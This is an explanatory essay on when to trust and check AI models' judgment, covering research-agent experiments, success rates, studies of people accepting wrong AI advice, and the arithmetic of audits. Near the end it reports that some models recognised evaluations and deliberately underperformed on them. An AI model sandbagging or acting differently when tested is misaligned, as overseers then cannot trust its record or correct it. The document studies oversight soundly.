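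The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed people only for logistical help, such as fixing the software around them, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. The agents did better than the researchers' collaborators had expected. Of the 11 who answered, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

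The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the first results were poor, and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few detectors without success, then argued that no detector of that kind could work.

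The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the experts, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. These reviews are therefore weak evidence of an ability to grade research. They were also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak rejection for papers that the experts considered clearly unacceptable.

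Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had worked for months, while the AI had only days. Some members of the core research team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. Still, a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar faults. That agent did, however, find real data with the kind of change it was meant to detect.

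### Success rates inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which draws on figures from the company's own staff, reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

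A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents' rate of success without help rose between March and October from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The limits on agents' performance at these tasks are therefore changing quickly.

The rates also varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones. A simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks would not predict this order, because code is usually easier to check than a written summary.

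How success was measured may explain some of this. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether a task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. A flawed summary can pass as a good one more easily than flawed code, which often fails visibly. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. The tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to feedback.

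### How well the theory fits

The studies by Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8, which did far better with a benchmark to guide it. We would expect this from the psychologists' account, but the benchmark provided feedback during the work, not during training. A human researcher would also make faster progress with a score every half hour. Neither study varied how the model had learned its judgment, so neither can show that poor training feedback caused the poor research.

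Some failures have little to do with missing feedback. Both papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned exceeded the page limit, which a program could check instantly. The agents also lost track of instructions as the days went on. Limited memory is a plausible cause, and it could make a model fail at a long project even if its judgment about each step were sound.

The evidence for undetected error is weaker than the evidence for poor judgment. Bowkis and colleagues predict research that looks convincing but is wrong, whereas the two rejected papers were hard to read and the expert reviewers could plainly see they were inadequate. The agents were also fairly honest, and dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and a less prepared reader might have missed more.

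A larger experiment shows how that could happen. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a project in which 936 agents published 936 studies in 12 weeks. Reviews based on the text alone missed flaws, including errors in the code, that agents caught by running the code and data. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones. The judges scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05, against 7.45).

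Times Higher Education reports that only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, although the gap in novelty scores looks small. Using such AI judges' scores as rewards would give agents little reason to look for new ideas and might reward the appearance of rigour. The high marks for rigour are also hard to interpret, because AI judges gave them and text-based review had already missed faults in the code.

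Bowkis and colleagues propose more direct tests, using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for others, or finished research that the model has not seen. For example, non-experts could review an agent's papers in a field where experts know the right answers. If training the agent on the non-experts' approval led them to accept a larger share of its wrong papers, the feared mechanism would occur in research as well as in short answers. If careful review methods kept that share low, there would be more reason to trust people to oversee work they could not have done themselves.

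## Deciding how far to rely on the judgment

Anyone with a model's answer in front of them can act on it, act on it but check a sample of similar answers, treat it as one opinion among several, or leave it out of the decision. Four questions help them choose:

1. Is the outcome predictable from what the model can see?
2. Did training reward correct answers, or something else, such as raters' approval?
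3. Do the tasks the model practised resemble this one?
4. On similar cases that someone has scored, was the model more confident when it was right than when it was wrong?

| Pattern of answers | Reliance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four | Act on it | Converting dates in files like those the model has handled correctly before |
| Yes to the first two, with some doubt about the match or the confidence | Act on it, with spot checks | Fixing bugs in an unfamiliar project that has good tests |
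| Fairly predictable, but training rewarded approval or nobody knows what it rewarded | Use it as one opinion | Deciding whether to enter a new market |
| Not predictable, or training rewarded the wrong thing for this task | Do not use it | Picking shares for next month |

A "no" to the first question is enough to rule out relying on the judgment, because no training can teach a model cues that don't exist. Doubts about the other three questions are less serious, since users can often resolve them by testing the model on their own cases.

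How far to rely on a model's judgment also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that actions nobody can undo, such as making a trade or deleting a database, need stricter limits than drafting an email. A user might therefore let a model draft emails without supervision but read each one before sending it.

### Whether a track record can replace knowledge of the training

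Most users can't answer the second and third questions. Tomašev and colleagues note that someone who hands work to a company's proprietary model can often see only its inputs and outputs. But if users can score the model's results on their own cases, they can directly measure how well it performs, which its training history would only help them predict. Even researchers in Klein's field usually identify human experts by their record of success, often as judged by colleagues.

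A good record can be luck, as Kahneman and Klein warn about successful investors. Suppose a firm tries 200 combinations of model and prompt on ten yes-or-no questions, and every answer is a guess. There is an 88% chance that at least one combination gets nine or more right. The firm can guard against this by testing the top-scoring combination on new questions.

A model's track record can also overstate its reliability if the tasks were too easy. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Users can create the same problem by giving a model their easiest cases first.

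Even an accurate track record is evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. A record also becomes less informative when the developer updates the model or the work changes. Knowing something about how the model was trained still helps, because it suggests where the model may fail and so which cases to test.

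### How many cases to check

If a model got 3% of its answers wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). So if a perfect checker finds no errors in 100 randomly sampled answers, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

Checkers miss errors, however. If a checker catches a share c of them, the limit becomes:

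3 ÷ (number of cases × c)

If a checker catches 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 100 shows only that the error rate is below about 5%. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment caught about 35% of a trained model's wrong answers, and at that rate the limit would rise to about 9%. If the catch rate is unknown, a clean sample can't set any limit, because a checker who notices nothing will report no errors whatever the error rate.

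A user can estimate a checker's catch rate by planting errors. If the checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If it is 36%, finding no errors in a sample of 100 puts an upper limit of about 8% on the model's error rate. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own, especially if training has already removed the mistakes that people notice.

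Klein's "premortem" method can help choose which errors to plant. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and because it brings out doubts that a committed team tends to suppress.

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. To show that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a checker who catches every error would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding one, and a checker who catches 60% of them would have to review about 5,000.

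### What a check is worth

Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of cases, each error costs $2,000, and a checker catches 60% of the errors in time to prevent the loss. The most a check is worth is:

0.05 × $2,000 × 0.60 = $60

Errors cost an average of $100 per case without checks and $40 with them, so checking saves money if it costs less than $60 per case, including the time spent on false alarms.

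Whether to use the model at all is a separate question. If its work brings in $80 per case before the cost of errors, using it unchecked loses $20 on average. With a $30 check, the remaining errors cost $40 on average, so the user gains $80 − $40 − $30 = $10. If the check cost $50, the user would lose $10, which is better than using the model unchecked but worse than not using it.

Confidence can make checking cheaper if it separates riskier answers from safer ones. Suppose half the answers have an 8% error rate and the other half 2%. Checking an answer is worth $96 in the first half and $24 in the second. At $40 per check, checking everything saves a net average of $20 per case, while checking only the riskier half saves $28 across all cases.

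### Letting an algorithm decide

Kahneman and Klein's five conditions for relying on a formula also apply to a language model that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision.

| Condition | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | The prompt and files contain what the decision depends on |
| A reliable and measurable criterion | The user can score the decisions |
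| A body of similar cases | There are enough past cases for a proper test |
| Benefits that justify the cost | The savings exceed the cost of testing and supervision |
| Little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete | The user expects the work to stay much the same, and repeats the test when the model changes |

They add that people must keep monitoring the algorithm's performance and any changes in its environment. But this is hard to maintain, because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, an effect called automation bias.

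### How often people accept bad advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

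In a later study, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. If supervisors caught errors at those two rates, the $60 check would be worth $42 or $20. However, the participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, since a model can usually solve simple puzzles. Trained auditors might also catch more errors.

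Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately used a weak model that was almost always wrong on these questions. In one experiment, access to its advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

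Small rewards and penalties, with a reminder before each question, helped only a little. People with access to the advice answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without it. The advice had about as strong an effect when it appeared automatically. A supervisor who sees a model's answer before thinking about the case is in a similar position.

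Expertise seems to help people somewhat when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Both groups did better on the same questions when they saw no AI label.

More detailed advice may not help people spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. People followed 67.8% of its correct advice with the plainest interface and 77.4% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. These figures imply that their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

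People can follow too much bad advice and reject too much good advice at the same time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which covers both errors. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical, or more trusting, reduces one error at the risk of increasing the other.

### Using the model as one opinion

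An alternative is to ask a person for a judgment before they see the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides.

Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. They used ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgments of news headlines. The new procedure was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

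The main reason was that people who had disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the new procedure independently reached the right answer 71% of the time. This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiments, where people readily followed the AI. People may defend an answer they have already given but easily accept one they see before thinking of their own.

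When the AI was wrong, the procedure scored about 12 points lower than people with AI advice. It scored higher overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so they were poor tiebreakers. These results come from recombining people's separate judgments, and a live trial might give different results.

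The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. If a judgment costs $30 and a third of cases need a second one, the second judgments add an average of $10 per case. If each error costs $2,000, making 4.45 fewer errors per 100 cases would save an average of $89 per case.

### Recasting a task so that more of it is checkable

Suppose a charity has 40 grant applications and enough money for ten. If it asks a model to pick the best ten, nobody can easily check the answer. But the charity can check much of the work that goes into the choice. It can compare each application with the written eligibility rules and use a spreadsheet to check that the budgets add up. A volunteer can look up the studies an applicant cites. The model can also predict how many people each project will reach, and the charity can later compare these predictions with the actual numbers. The trustees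 still have to decide which projects matter most.

Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and would keep splitting any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. This rule works best when the parts are fairly independent.

Some of a result's value may depend on how its parts fit together. The ten applications with the highest separate scores might all serve the same neighbourhood, and a speech can be accurate in every sentence and still fail to persuade anyone. Small chances of error also add up. If a task has ten parts, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%.

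Splitting a task can also tempt people to answer an easier question than the original one. Kahneman and Klein describe a test in which people hear that a student could read fluently at age four and then guess her average grade at graduation. Most guess a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although early reading and later grades are only loosely related. A charity could make the same mistake if it ranked projects by expected attendance because attendance is easy to count.

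The trustees can reduce this risk by reading the ten chosen applications together before approving them. They could also choose ten themselves from an earlier year's applications, without seeing the scores, and compare the two lists. If the lists differ a lot, the checkable parts probably leave out something the trustees care about.

### Asking when to delegate instead of whether a model is aligned

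Some writers on AI alignment argue that people should ask under what conditions they can safely delegate a task to a model, instead of trying to verify that it is aligned before giving it important work. The argument is about using AI to evaluate other AI systems, which involves deciding what counts as misaligned behaviour and testing for it. A model can test for behaviour that someone has already defined. But general principles don't settle every case, so deciding what counts as misaligned takes discretion, and there is no independent standard to check the result against.

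Researchers can rely on many scientific results they have never reproduced because others can examine the procedures and challenge the conclusions. By analogy, the argument goes, people could trust a model without fully understanding it if it can handle cases the rules leave open, behaves predictably in unusual cases, and is corrigible, meaning that people can find its mistakes and it accepts correction.

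For most everyday decisions, asking about delegation is more useful. A perfectly aligned model still couldn't predict share prices, and a model whose alignment nobody has verified can safely sort files if the user keeps a backup. The four questions at the start of the section are also about particular tasks, not the model as a whole.

However, the argument doesn't remove the need for verification, because someone has to establish that the model is predictable and corrigible, and people can correct only the mistakes they find. Scientists also have reputations to lose and colleagues who can hold them accountable, which gives others a reason to trust them that may not apply to a model.

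A model might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models recognised evaluations, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on them. A record of how a model did on obvious tests could therefore be misleading. Users can avoid this problem in routine work by auditing finished cases at random, so that the model has no sign of which ones they will check.

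Random audits offer little protection if a single undetected error could be disastrous, or if the auditors don't know what an error looks like. Deciding what counts as misaligned behaviour may have both problems. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, people would keep such work unless they could split it into parts they can verify. A model could do it under the argument from discretion, but only if people could find the model's mistakes, which is the hardest condition to meet in this kind of work.
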